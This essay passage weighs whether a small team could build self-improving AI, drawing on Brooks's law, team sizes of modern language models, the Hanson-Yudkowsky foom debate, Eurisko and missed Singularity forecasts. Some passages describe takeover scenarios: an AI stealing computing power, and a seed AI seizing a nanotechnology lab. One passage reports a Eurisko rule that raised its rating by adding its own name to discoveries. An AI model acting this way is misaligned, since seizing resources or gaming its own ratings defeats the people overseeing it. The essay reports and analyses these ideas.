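Jakulin hoped his shared framework of April 2001 would get around the limits of a small team. Separate groups could work on spatial thought, classification or self-analysis without breaking one another's work, and everyone would reuse the same components, since an AI is too complex to rewrite every few years. Goertzel replied that he hoped to release something similar later that year. He thought 15 to 30 people could turn his own program into a real AI in one to three years, though he would welcome more.

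Leitl replied that thousands of teams had already failed. This is evidence against the idea that numbers alone are enough, but weaker evidence against Jakulin's framework, because those teams had mostly written separate programs that did not fit together. Jakulin answered that progress usually comes in small steps, and that the real choice was how much knowledge people should supply and how much the machine should find itself.

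Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an operating system for IBM's mainframe computers, and added programmers when it fell behind schedule. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need time to learn the work, and teaching them takes time from the people already doing it. Everyone also has more colleagues to keep informed. If each of n people has to coordinate with all the others, there are n(n−1)/2 links between them.

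Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and each pair of colleagues has to spend one of those hours talking. A team of six has 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. Each member spends five hours talking and has 35 left, so the team gets 210 hours of other work done. The table shows how these figures change as the team grows.

| People | Links | Hours left per person | Hours of work by the team |
|---|---|---|---|
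| 6 | 15 | 35 | 210 |
| 12 | 66 | 29 | 348 |
| 20 | 190 | 21 | 420 |
| 30 | 435 | 11 | 330 |
| 41 | 820 | 0 | 0 |

Output peaks at 20 or 21 people, and a team of 41 spends all its time communicating. Brooks himself called his law an outrageous oversimplification, and in practice managers avoid this outcome by dividing the work. A hundred people who all deal with one another have 4,950 links. If they are split into ten groups of ten and only the ten leaders talk across groups, 495 links remain. How many people can usefully work on a project therefore depends on how easily the work can be divided. The law also concerns builders, and it gives no reason to do without outside reviewers, since a stranger who reads the published code and reports a bug takes up only an hour of one person's time.

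Michael Wilson, an AI designer and software engineer, thought that a general AI could not be split into parts for different people to design independently. Justin Corwin reposted Wilson's view to SL4 from a smaller list in 2005. Wilson had tried to design such a system with others and found that this worked only for trivial things, because the design was extremely hard to explain and nobody could safely ignore the parts they were not working on. He would not have been surprised if the first general AI was in effect the work of one "mad genius" architect, perhaps with a team to carry out instructions and design the less central parts.

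Corwin knew of no one who had produced both the theory and the complete design of anything complex. Even Google, he wrote, which seemed to be the simple idea of two graduate students, came to depend on computer clusters, a file system and MapReduce software that Larry Page and Sergey Brin had not designed. These shaped the company in ways its founders had not planned. A lone designer also makes conceptual mistakes, gets stuck on his own theories or runs out of ideas. Corwin thought AI needed several people doing significant work on its core, but not a whole research center.

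Brooks had seen merit in both positions. He thought a good system must look like the work of one mind, and he recommended small teams in which a chief programmer designs the software and up to nine others help. But OS/360 had taken about 5,000 person-years, so a team of ten working at the same rate would have needed 500 years.

### Having an idea and building a system

The history of deep learning gives both Wilson and Corwin some support. Three people at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, built the network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and led most of the field to adopt deep learning. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3 percent of the test pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. They trained it in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games. In 2017 eight researchers, nearly all at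 Google, introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its central mechanism, attention, lets the network weigh how much each word in a text matters to every other. They trained their largest model for three and a half days on eight chips.

Teams this small would have suited Yudkowsky's plan, but both relied on other people's work. The paper on the image network cites 26 earlier works, and the full version of the transformer paper cites 40. The transformer's attention mechanism came from three researchers in 2014, and the method for adjusting its weights came from two others. These counts leave out most of the labor. The 2012 image network learned from 1.2 million labeled pictures in ImageNet, a collection whose creators at Princeton and Stanford had hired nearly 50,000 people over the internet to check the labels. The three Toronto researchers who built the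 network could download the collection. A closed team can use such work too, as long as other people keep publishing it.

The systems that grew out of these ideas took many more people to build. In June 2015 Sam Altman proposed to Elon Musk that their new laboratory should start with seven to ten people and grow from there, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He left open which of its work to publish. The table shows how many people are named in OpenAI's papers on its main language models, with other projects for comparison.

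| Work | Year | People named |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto image network | 2012 | 3 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 8 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 6 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 31 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 280 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | over 3,000 |
| A.X K2, a South Korean national project | 2026 | 43 |

These lists are a rough measure. Some companies credit everyone who helped, including lawyers and managers, and nobody credits the people who wrote the training text. But recent reports from smaller projects also name far more people than the papers that introduced the ideas. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists its researchers and engineers alphabetically by first name, and more than 80 of them come before the letter J. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026), which describes a family of open models from Google, names more than 80 contributors with surnames from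 A to G alone.

The kinds of work matter as much as the totals. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides its 43 contributors into 18 who designed and trained the model, 20 who prepared data, two who worked on computing infrastructure and three who handled business and legal compliance. GPT-4's contributors fall into groups for initial training, vision, training by reward, evaluation and deployment, among others. A group of six could cover all these fields only if each member knew several of them well.

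Developers can divide the work of modern training rather well, although Wilson expected a general AI to be too tightly connected for that. *K2-Horizon* describes how the team built its largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, in stages that each started from the weights the previous one produced. In one of the later stages, the team trained five separate copies of the model by reward, one each for search, office work, the use of software tools, scientific reasoning and following instructions. It then merged their weights into one model. The merge took a few minutes and kept most of what each copy had gained. The people who built the search exercises did not need to understand the science exercises, because a merge would combine the results. The finished network is at least as tightly connected as Wilson expected, but the connections formed during training, so no designer had to understand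 them all.

Specialists also have to find out whether a published idea still works in a large system. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives an example. In an ordinary deep network, each layer adds its result to a shared stream of numbers. Researchers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, published a design that splits the stream into several parallel ones and lets every layer mix them. The design fits in a few equations, but when DeepSeek stacked many such layers, training often became unstable. Only a team that trains large models would have met this problem. If the mixing strengthens a signal by only 5 percent per layer, the signal is about nineteen times as strong after sixty layers. DeepSeek's researchers prevented this amplification by requiring the mixing weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1 in every row and column. They then had to write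 special code to limit the overhead this change added.

DeepSeek also took a great deal from its competitors and from universities. Its report cites eight works by outsiders in the few pages that describe the model's overall structure, including the transformer paper and a work on a training method called Muon. DeepSeek estimated that the resulting model trailed the best closed ones by three to six months in reasoning. The K2 Team credits nine published works for the standard parts of its networks. It copied the depth, width and attention layout of three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and added only three components of its own.

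A small group can learn a reasonable amount about network design from published research, but much less about data. According to the K2 Team, data preparation is the part of the work that even open releases disclose least often. The team's own account of it takes up about half of a report of more than 130 pages.

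## Could a self-improving program make up for a small team?

Yudkowsky's main reply to the objections about money, labor, data and expertise was that a team only has to build a program good enough at AI design to improve itself, and the program would do the rest. The objections all depend on the assumption that people have to produce the whole of a superhuman AI. If he was right, the size of the team matters only until the program can improve itself.

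### The loop and its arithmetic

Yudkowsky gave a full account of the process in late 2008, when he debated Robin Hanson on a blog they shared. The posts make up most of Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), where "foom" means that an AI suddenly becomes far more capable than anything around it. In one of his examples, somebody asks an AI for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. To the AI this is an ordinary programming problem, except that its own memory uses such an algorithm. The loop then runs like this:

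1. The AI finds a better algorithm.
2. It replaces the corresponding part of its own code.
3. It now remembers more of what bears on a problem, so it is a slightly better programmer.
4. It looks for the next improvement with this greater skill.

Yudkowsky argued that human progress has never worked this way, because writing and science made later inventions easier but left the brain that does the inventing almost as evolution made it. He compared the two cases to two ways of using a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $30 after three years, while one who buys more bonds with it gets compound growth.

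Whether the loop leads anywhere depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose the first round adds an amount g to the program's ability, and each later round adds k times as much as the one before. After n rounds, the total gain is

g + gk + gk² + … + gkⁿ⁻¹ = g(1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k).

If k is below 1, kⁿ shrinks toward zero and the total never exceeds g/(1 − k). If k is above 1, every round adds more than the last and the total grows without limit.

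Yudkowsky's example of a low k was an optimizing compiler, a program that translates source code into fast machine code. A programmer can run it on its own source code, then repeat the process with the faster version. Yudkowsky supposed that the first pass makes the compiler 20 percent faster, and that the time saved allows a further gain of 4 percent, then 0.8 percent. Here k is 0.2, and the total gain approaches 25 percent. The table shows the results for other values of k, with the same first gain and a program whose ability starts at 100.

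| Rounds | Total gain, k = 0.2 | Total gain, k = 0.9 | Total gain, k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 24.8 | 54 | 66 |
| 10 | 25 | 130 | 319 |
| 20 | 25 | 176 | 1,145 |
| 50 | 25 | 199 | 23,278 |
| Limit | 25 | 200 | none |

After three rounds, the programs with k at 0.9 and 1.1 still look similar, so a team could watch its AI improve itself for a while without knowing whether k was above or below 1.

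In practice, k would change as the program improved. Hanson argued in 1998 that people usually make the easiest improvements first, so the remaining ones get harder as the worker gets smarter, which lowers k. More hardware could raise it. Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the changes it had already planned. If it rented or stole ten thousand times as much computing power, each later improvement would also run on the larger hardware, and k might pass 1. He expected self-improvement either to die out quickly or to explode, because a steady, moderate pace would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

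The value of k also doesn't determine how long a round takes. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In the reactor, k was the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to, and Fermi let it rise to 1.0006. The reaction doubled only every two minutes because it depended on a small share of neutrons that appear late. If the neutrons that appear at once had reached the same k by themselves, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that can rewrite itself in an hour and one that has to wait months for its next training run could have the same k but improve at very different speeds.

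A k below 1 would still help a small team. If each improvement people make leads to further ones in this way, the total improvement is 1/(1 − k) times what they contribute themselves. With k at 0.9, six people would do the work of sixty. They would need a k of 0.998 to match the more than 3,000 people named in the paper on Google's Gemini 2.5. But Google would get the same multiplier if it used such a program too. An early start can outweigh a difference in staff only when k exceeds 1.

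### How good must the program be to begin with?

In a message that Leitl quoted on 3 October 2000, Hal Finney argued that people would have to build a superhuman intelligence unaided before self-improvement could take off. He reasoned that an IQ of 100 was clearly not enough to work out how to make an AI, or somebody would have done it years ago. An AI of ordinary intelligence would therefore be no better at it than people were. He expected slow, frustrating progress, with companies putting each improved version to use, so that a superhuman AI would not take society by surprise.

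That AI researchers had not succeeded by 2000 doesn't prove they weren't intelligent enough. They may have needed more time or faster computers, and Finney himself thought that people might succeed eventually. His point is stronger if it is about the amount of work required. An AI as able as one good researcher adds one researcher to a field that already has thousands, which hardly speeds it up. But a team with enough computers could add ten thousand researchers by running that many copies of the program.

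Leitl answered that creating intelligence does not take great intelligence: "co-evolution is dirt stupid, yet it came up with us". (In co-evolution, species adapt to one another as they evolve.) He thought people could take the same principles much further. He also wrote that below a certain level of hardware, even the best possible software would not go beyond the human scale.

Evolution, which has no intelligence, took an enormous number of attempts to produce humans. Yudkowsky cites a rough estimate of 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. If the supercomputer ASCI White had tested one organism with each operation, testing 10³⁰ would have taken over six billion years. Leitl's example shows that a process without intelligence can create a mind, but a small team would not have the computing power to run that process.

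A less intelligent designer can compensate by making more attempts, and Yudkowsky used this to set lower and upper bounds on how capable an AI must be to start the loop of self-improvement. He thought the loop would need much more than a better compiler or evolutionary algorithm. It should need less than an AI with the ability of the mathematician John von Neumann that worked faster, and on more problems at once, than any human designers had. If even that AI could not design a better one, people couldn't either. But he allowed that Finney might be right. A mouse would probably do no better than chance at redesigning mice, and an AI might contribute little until it could do computer science as well as people, so its programmers would have to drive its progress until then.

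In August 2003, Anders Sandberg discussed on the Extropians list how the size of project needed depends on where a self-improving AI has to start. He laid out eight scenarios based on whether an AI could rapidly develop itself, whether it would have to be very complex before it could start, and whether people would see the result as powerful. If rapid self-development is possible and the complexity threshold is low, the problem is to find the right seed. Small groups can then succeed, and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project has only a partial advantage. If the threshold is high, amateurs are unlikely to get there and the giant projects win. Sandberg wrote that anyone who believed the threshold was high needed a giant project, and that otherwise "just enough brains or luck" would do.

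In his other four scenarios, general intelligence is too messy to fit into a seed, so AI advances step by step, and reaching superintelligence takes a broad research base or a huge push. A small team can therefore succeed only if a program can take over its own development while it is still simple, which Sandberg understood Yudkowsky to believe.

The scheme also gave believers in a low threshold a reason for secrecy. Sandberg warned that if policymakers came to share that belief, they might treat AI research like homemade bioweapons, and he told his readers to "expect marines kicking in doors". He thought people nobody had heard of were probably working on AI in cellars, and wrote that he would be seriously worried if he believed in a low threshold.

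### Where Eurisko stalled

The best evidence for a low threshold would have been a simple program that kept improving itself. Lenat's Eurisko, which had won a war-game tournament with fleets it helped to design, came closest. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, which Lenat wrote in a language that let them operate on one another. A rule for finding better rules could therefore be applied to a rule for finding better fleets. In Yudkowsky's example, Eurisko started with a heuristic to investigate extreme cases and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. Lenat spent most of his effort finding a way to write the rules so that changing them wouldn't usually break them. Leitl later hoped to solve the same problem by evolving the mutation procedures.

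Eurisko improved some of its rules for changing rules, and these produced a few more improvements. Then its progress stalled as k, in the model's terms, fell below 1, and Lenat could not get it to improve further. Yudkowsky's explanation was that Eurisko made changes either blindly or by simple procedures, so it used up the improvements it could find that way and lacked the deeper understanding needed to find others.

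Even before it stalled, Eurisko depended on its author. Lenat regularly removed bad rules. He estimated that he deserved about 60 percent of the credit for the tournament victory and the program 40 percent, and said neither could have won alone. He also reported that one rule got a high rating by finding valuable discoveries and adding its own name to the list of discoverers. A program that rates its own improvements may likewise only be getting better at raising its ratings.

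One able person had built a program that could rewrite its own methods, but it did not lead to runaway self-improvement. This is evidence against a very low threshold for such improvement, though a better design might still have crossed it. Yudkowsky concluded that the next program needed more insight, while Lenat concluded that it needed more knowledge and started Cyc.

### The firm that improves its own tools

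Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which had found a set of tools that could improve one another. It planned to spend millions on improving them in private, selling a few minor patents but keeping the main advances for its own toolmakers. Once its costs were low enough, it planned to expand suddenly and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that such a firm had even a tiny chance of succeeding. He pointed out that tools have always helped people make better tools, but that no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

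Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. Engelbart's team used its tools to make better ones, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had a skilled team and had understood the most powerful invention of the century earlier than almost anyone. But the tools did not make his team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled to the future and seen modern software, because useful tools also require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

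Yudkowsky replied that a computer gave Engelbart's team perhaps a 10 percent advantage on some problems and left the rest of the work to people, so k was below 1. A mouse, he wrote, "doesn't run off and write better mice". He added that things might have gone differently if every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. This explains why Engelbart's failure does not refute the idea of a seed AI, but it leaves Yudkowsky without a successful precedent. By his own account, only Eurisko had ever improved its own ability to improve itself, and it stalled.

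### A few insights or a great deal of content?

The debaters disagreed most about what a mind is made of. Hanson thought it was mainly content, meaning facts and everything else that helps a mind direct its attention well, so he defended Cyc. He expected AI builders to converge on common standards, as the makers of other technologies had, and to trade what their systems had learned. He wrote that people who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that share improvements. In a 2010 post he compared a mind to New York, which works well because people have got countless details right, and said that nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to produce a city that suddenly dominates the world.

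Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depended mostly on architecture, and that designing the architecture depended mostly on deep insights. He expected a well-designed mind to need less data than a person does, and thought a few programmers could teach it at first and it could later learn from material online. His evidence was that the human brain is only about three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet only people build spacecraft. He took this to mean that a modest change in design can have enormous effects. He also thought human reasoning had so many visible flaws that a designer could go well beyond it just by correcting them. Hanson replied that a person can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to build a car.

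The evidence favors Hanson on how much content an AI needs. The models that finally worked learned from trillions of words, far more than any person hears or reads. Whether insights or details matter more is harder to settle. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, attributes the gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many small changes that add up. This is close to Hanson's view of how tools and cities improve.

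In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues reported results closer to Yudkowsky's view. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's group tested the main innovations in small models and added estimates from other research, but could explain less than a hundredfold gain. They then compared networks of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage over an older design grows with scale. The switch to the transformer accounted for most of the gain they could explain.

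So a few insights may have mattered most, as Yudkowsky expected. But the researchers who introduced the transformer published it, and nobody could see its full value without very large computers. An insight gives a project a lasting lead only if the project can keep it secret and afford to exploit it.

### Would one project keep the gains?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asked why the most advanced country doesn't pull further and further ahead if knowledge leads to more knowledge. His answer was that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by 3 percent because China could easily adopt what others had already discovered. The ancestors of humans did pull away from those of chimpanzees, because a useful mutation in one species did not spread to the other. He described two extreme cases for AI.

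| | One project pulls ahead | Many projects advance together |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs | So different that each AI has to relearn everything from data | Similar enough for AIs to trade skills and code |
| Research results | Leading projects keep them secret | Projects publish or sell them |
| Main source of progress | The AI's changes to itself | Research across the whole economy |
| Projects that fall behind | A gap of seven days becomes a technological gulf | They import cheap knowledge and catch up |

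If the returns on self-improvement are large enough, the other conditions hardly matter. Yudkowsky imagined an AI finding a trick that gives it superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology five seconds later. The nearest rival would be very unlikely to find the same trick in those five seconds. He still leaned toward a single project pulling ahead, mostly because he expected large returns, but Hanson's arguments and the rapid progress of open-source chess programs had persuaded him that the alternative was possible.

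He doubted that AIs would trade what they knew. In 2008 he wrote that two AIs that each see an apple for the first time form their own concepts of it, which are in effect in different languages. For the same reason, nobody can simply copy knowledge between the weights of two separately trained models today. But language models can exchange knowledge through text. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written with the help of its R1 model, to train smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. These models became much better at mathematics, even though their designs differed from R1's. Developers can also use the answers of a competitor's public model in this way, so a company that sells access to its AI helps its competitors catch up.

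### AI research by AI

The self-improvement loop now exists in a limited form, and researchers have begun to measure it. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, which relies on the company's Gemini models, had sped up an important routine in Gemini's own training by 23 percent, which shortened the training by 1 percent. An AI had thus helped make its successors slightly cheaper to train. People were already tripling efficiency each year, and at that rate the whole field gains 1 percent in roughly three days.

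Estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers vary widely. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average, they said they used Claude in about 60 percent of their work and that it made them 50 percent more productive. But in a trial in early 2025, the evaluation group METR gave 16 experienced programmers a total of 246 tasks in software they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19 percent longer with AI, yet believed afterward that it had made them 20 percent faster. Models have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026, but the programmers' misjudgment is a good reason not to rely on surveys.

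AI agents have since taken on much larger jobs. Genewein and colleagues report that in 2026 agents translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Agents also found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, confirmed them and drafted fixes. A small team can now rent agents to do work that would have required a large staff in 2001.

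Faster programming doesn't speed up every part of AI progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5 and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10. AI that does research acts most directly on the algorithms. If it doubled the pace of progress there, efficiency would grow ninefold a year instead of threefold, and the total would rise from 11 to 34. Hardware improvements and spending would still depend on factories and investors.

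In 2008 Hanson thought that Yudkowsky's scenario required an AI to become about 10²⁰ times as capable within a week. Yudkowsky answered that he meant something slower. He thought it might take some years to bring the AI to the critical point, and a further 100-fold to 1,000,000-fold gain before it could develop nanotechnology. If capability grew as fast as effective computing power, at tenfold a year, gains of that size would take two to six years.

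Whether growth speeds up from here depends on a quantity similar to k. Economists ask how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If AI does all the research, more efficient software means more researchers. Each doubling then takes less time than the last if the figure is above 1, and more time if it is below 1. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2 and a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6. The data come from human research and leave both outcomes open. Genewein and colleagues write that the automation of AI research has only just begun and that nobody knows when obstacles will slow it down.

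One likely obstacle is the computing power needed for experiments. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used ten years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to examine whether extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips. They found that researchers can do so quite easily in their basic model, but hardly at all in a second model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. If the second model is right, even a small team with a brilliant automated researcher would soon have to wait for its experiments to finish.

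So far the gains have gone to several companies and their customers. In 2008 Yudkowsky listed, as one of the less likely courses, an AI that its makers only partly understand and that improves fairly smoothly through their efforts, which describes the rise of language models well. Competitors have also stayed close. At tenfold growth a year, DeepSeek's lag of three to six months is a factor of about two or three in effective computing power. If automated research raised growth to tenfold a month, a three-month lead would become a factor of a thousand, and the other projects might well be unable to catch up with the leader. The leader would probably be one of the largest projects, because automated researchers run on chips and the companies with the most chips can run the most researchers.

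## When did they expect success, and what did their projects produce?

Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to do most of the work of building itself, so he expected success soon. Between 1996 and 2002 he gave at least six different dates for the Singularity. Some were predictions, and others were targets by which he wanted or needed to finish. The distinction matters because a missed prediction is evidence that the forecaster misunderstood the problem, while a project can miss a target simply for lack of money.

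### Dates before 2001

His earliest date for the Singularity was 2021, which he calculated in a 1996 essay, according to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*. The date did not depend on any team. He assumed that computers double in speed every two years, and that machines as intelligent as people would take over the design work. After the first doubling they would think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so the speed would become infinite four years after machines matched people. The calculation ignores the time needed to build a chip factory, which does not halve when the designer thinks twice as fast.

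In September 1999 a list member asked Yudkowsky where his figure of 2020 came from. He answered that AI researchers would need that long to "think their way out of a cardboard box" if he was not running things. He labeled this date "Current Rate No Singularity", meaning the date to expect if progress continued at its current pace and no other radical technology arrived first. He said he would like to have the work done by 2005.

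A month later he wrote out a hoped-for schedule, *The next 100 months*. In it, little happens until 2007. The seed AI starts running on 8 January 2008, has begun to rewrite itself completely by nine in the morning, takes over a small nanotechnology laboratory at ten, and completes the Singularity at two in the afternoon.

The plan of January 2000 set a target of 2010, with 2005 preferable. Yudkowsky wrote that 2010 was the probable deadline for building AI before nanotechnology, which he feared would destroy humanity, though it was "not the most likely date". He gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2012, and recent breakthroughs had made him consider 2010 or earlier. At the current rate he expected AI in 2020, about ten years too late, and he intended the plan to make up that time.

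He also estimated how long the early stages would take, though he called all the times wild guesses. The programming language Flare would have its first public release in six months to a year. Aicore, the general reasoning program, would do something impressive in two to three years and have a substantial number of users after four. He admitted this made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic", but it left six years for a compiler that could improve itself, a worldwide pool of shared AI knowledge, and the seed AI. He thought it pointless to schedule these stages so early, so he left the hardest part of the project whatever time remained before the deadline, without estimating how long it would take.

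Others in the movement had similar hopes. According to the *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, Singularitarians' predictions ranged from the time of its writing to about 2030, and the most optimistic ones for a sudden takeoff fell between 2005 and 2010.

### The forecast of 2001

In January 2001, after he had dropped the open-source industry, Yudkowsky announced that his expected date for the Singularity had moved from 2025 to 2008. Fehlinger (2001), in *What's in store for 2008?*, was delighted. He thought he remembered that the date had once been 2035, when he would be 83, and now the Singularity might come before he had paid off his mortgage. But he did not believe the new date, because he expected the technology of 2008 to be too crude to match biological machinery, even with all the computers on the planet joined together, unless there was a breakthrough in hardware.

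Yudkowsky told him not to count on escaping the mortgage, because the range still went up to 2020. He had changed the date mainly because of the cheaper design and the lower estimate of computing power. He added that nanotechnology, and to a lesser extent cognitive science and commercial AI, had moved faster than he expected. He had also changed his question, from how ludicrous it was to think he would ever collect Social Security to when he had to do something if he wanted to do it before the Singularity. He was now looking for the earliest date at which the Singularity might happen, instead of a date by which it almost certainly would have. That change can move an estimate from 2025 to 2008 without any new knowledge about AI.

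Samantha Atkins asked "Where is the beef?" and got a list of steps with no dates or sums of money. But the Institute did publish a forecast that year that its "final-stage AI" would surpass people "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The Institute called the date only a guess and said it depended heavily on funding. Garfinkel (2022) quotes the passage in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* as one of Yudkowsky's clear misses.

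Yudkowsky gave the same forecast more precisely on the Extropians list on 15 October 2001. His probability curve peaked at 2008 to 2010 and fell below 5 percent at 2005 and 2020, on the conditions that no nuclear war or similar upheaval intervened and that a Singularity Institute existed. The next day Leitl joked that a date of 2040 or 2050 let a forecaster escape embarrassment by retiring to a home for the elderly. Yudkowsky replied that fear of looking foolish was a poor basis for a strategy, and he accepted that he might be wrong. He put nine-tenths of the probability between 2005 and 2020, and said he would extend the range to 2025 if nobody made an organized effort. He called a Singularity in 2050 "beyond the fringes of probability".

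By January 2002, Yudkowsky considered 2008 to 2015 the most likely years within the same range. He later explained that he had started with this narrower guess and moved both ends outward until anything beyond them seemed unlikely. Psychologists have found that people who make ranges this way usually stop too soon because their first guess biases them.

### Finney's doubts

On 2 October 2000, Brian Atkins asked the list to look at the reality of "the next 20 years (max)". Finney answered that superhuman AI could easily take longer, because nanotechnology might not arrive in time, computer speeds might level off as every earlier technology had, and software might keep improving as slowly as before. He also pointed out that AI researchers had a record of being too optimistic.

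Brian Atkins replied that Finney might be right, in which case Leitl had nothing to worry about. But Atkins and Leitl had been arguing about whether to police AI research, and Atkins wanted to know what Leitl would do if Finney's reasons turned out to be wrong. The question was fair, since people prepare for fires they don't expect, but it gave Finney no reason to change his estimate. He repeated that he doubted whether anyone could develop AI so quickly.

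Leitl was less relaxed. "I wish I could *know* this," he wrote of the researchers' over-optimism, because too much was at stake. He agreed that mainstream software was hardly improving, but he would have been very surprised not to see primitive molecular circuits within twenty years. Within two days, in an exchange with Andrew Lias, a newcomer to the list, he wrote that he thought the Singularity was most likely slightly after 2020 and would be surprised if it had not happened by 2050. Lias privately agreed about 2050 but refused to name a date in public. He argued that if the date passed, the group would look foolish, and people might ignore its warnings when they mattered most.

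The table lists the main forecasts and their outcomes. The best models of December 2026 do not qualify as superhuman AI here, because they surpass people in many fields but not yet in all.

| Forecaster | Date given | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | 2021 | Prediction | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, January 2000 | 2010, preferably 2005 | Target | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, January 2000 | 2020 at the current rate | Prediction | Missed |
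| Finney, October 2000 | Could easily be after 2020 | Prediction | Correct |
| Leitl, October 2000 | Likeliest slightly after 2020, very probably by 2050 | Prediction | Open |
| Dan Clemmensen, October 2001 | 2006 | Prediction | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, October 2001 | Nine chances in ten of 2005 to 2020 | Prediction | Missed |

If Yudkowsky split the 10 percent outside his range evenly, he gave a date after 2020 about a 5 percent chance. Leitl's curve peaked after 2020 and had a long tail, so he must have given it at least a 50 percent chance. The actual outcome was therefore about ten times as likely under Leitl's forecast as under Yudkowsky's. One miss does not prove much, since even a perfect forecaster's 90 percent ranges miss one time in ten. But the forecast's dependence on funding does not excuse the miss, because in October 2001 Yudkowsky's only conditions were that an institute exist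 and that civilization survive, and both were met. Without an institute he would have allowed until 2025, which has also passed.

Finney's reasons have held up fairly well. Neither the nanotechnology the list discussed nor Leitl's molecular circuits arrived. The clock speed of desktop processors rose from about one gigahertz in early 2001 to three or four within a few years, but has climbed only slowly since. This hurt Yudkowsky's plan in particular, because he was counting on fast chips to do in sequence what the brain does in parallel. Chipmakers kept increasing total computing power by adding more processors that work side by side, which suited neural networks better than it suited his design.

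Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, tested the charge of over-optimism on a collection of 257 predictions about AI. Ninety-five of them gave a date, and more than a third of these placed AI 15 to 25 years ahead. This was true of both experts and non-experts, and of people writing decades apart, so most of the earlier dates had passed without result. Finney could have used this finding against Leitl as well, whose peak was a little over 20 years away. Yudkowsky's peak, at seven to nine years, was earlier than the usual forecast. People on the list had also wondered whether forecasters expect the Singularity within their own lifetimes. Clemmensen, who was in his fifties, expected it sooner than Yudkowsky did at 22. Armstrong and Sotala found no tendency in their collection for people to predict AI within their own lifetimes.

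### How far did the Singularity Institute get?

The first step in the sequence that Yudkowsky gave Samantha Atkins was the tax exemption, which the Institute obtained within three months. The second was a design detailed enough for engineers to start work on, and the Institute never finished it.

Yudkowsky had called Flare, a new programming language, the most conventional project in his plan, one he could hand to somebody else. The Institute launched it in July 2001 under Dmitriy Myshkin. According to its documentation, which Garfinkel quotes, programmers would use Flare for problems they could not realistically solve in any other language. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its cancellation to 2003. Work had apparently stopped earlier, since the 2005 copy of Wikipedia's article *Yudkowsky* reports that the Institute shelved Flare within a year. The Institute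 had decided that inventing a language to tackle AI merely reflected ignorance of the problem's theoretical foundations. It tentatively planned to use C++ or Java instead, once a full-scale programming effort began.

The projects mainly produced writing. In 2001 the Institute published a short book on seed AI and a longer one, *Creating Friendly AI*, on how to give such a program benevolent goals. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* followed in April 2002. Garfinkel, who says he has not read these works properly, knows of no promising later research that builds on the designs. The writing on goals had more influence and helped start the study of how to make advanced AI safe.

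For its first three and a half years the Institute had one full-time employee, Yudkowsky. Christian Rovner, himself a volunteer, coordinated the volunteers from 2002. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4 that the Institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he was thinking of writing a book on rationality to attract them. Tyler Emerson became the director, and the second employee, in March 2004. That June the Institute named as its second researcher Michael Wilson, the British software engineer who thought one mad genius might build the first general AI.

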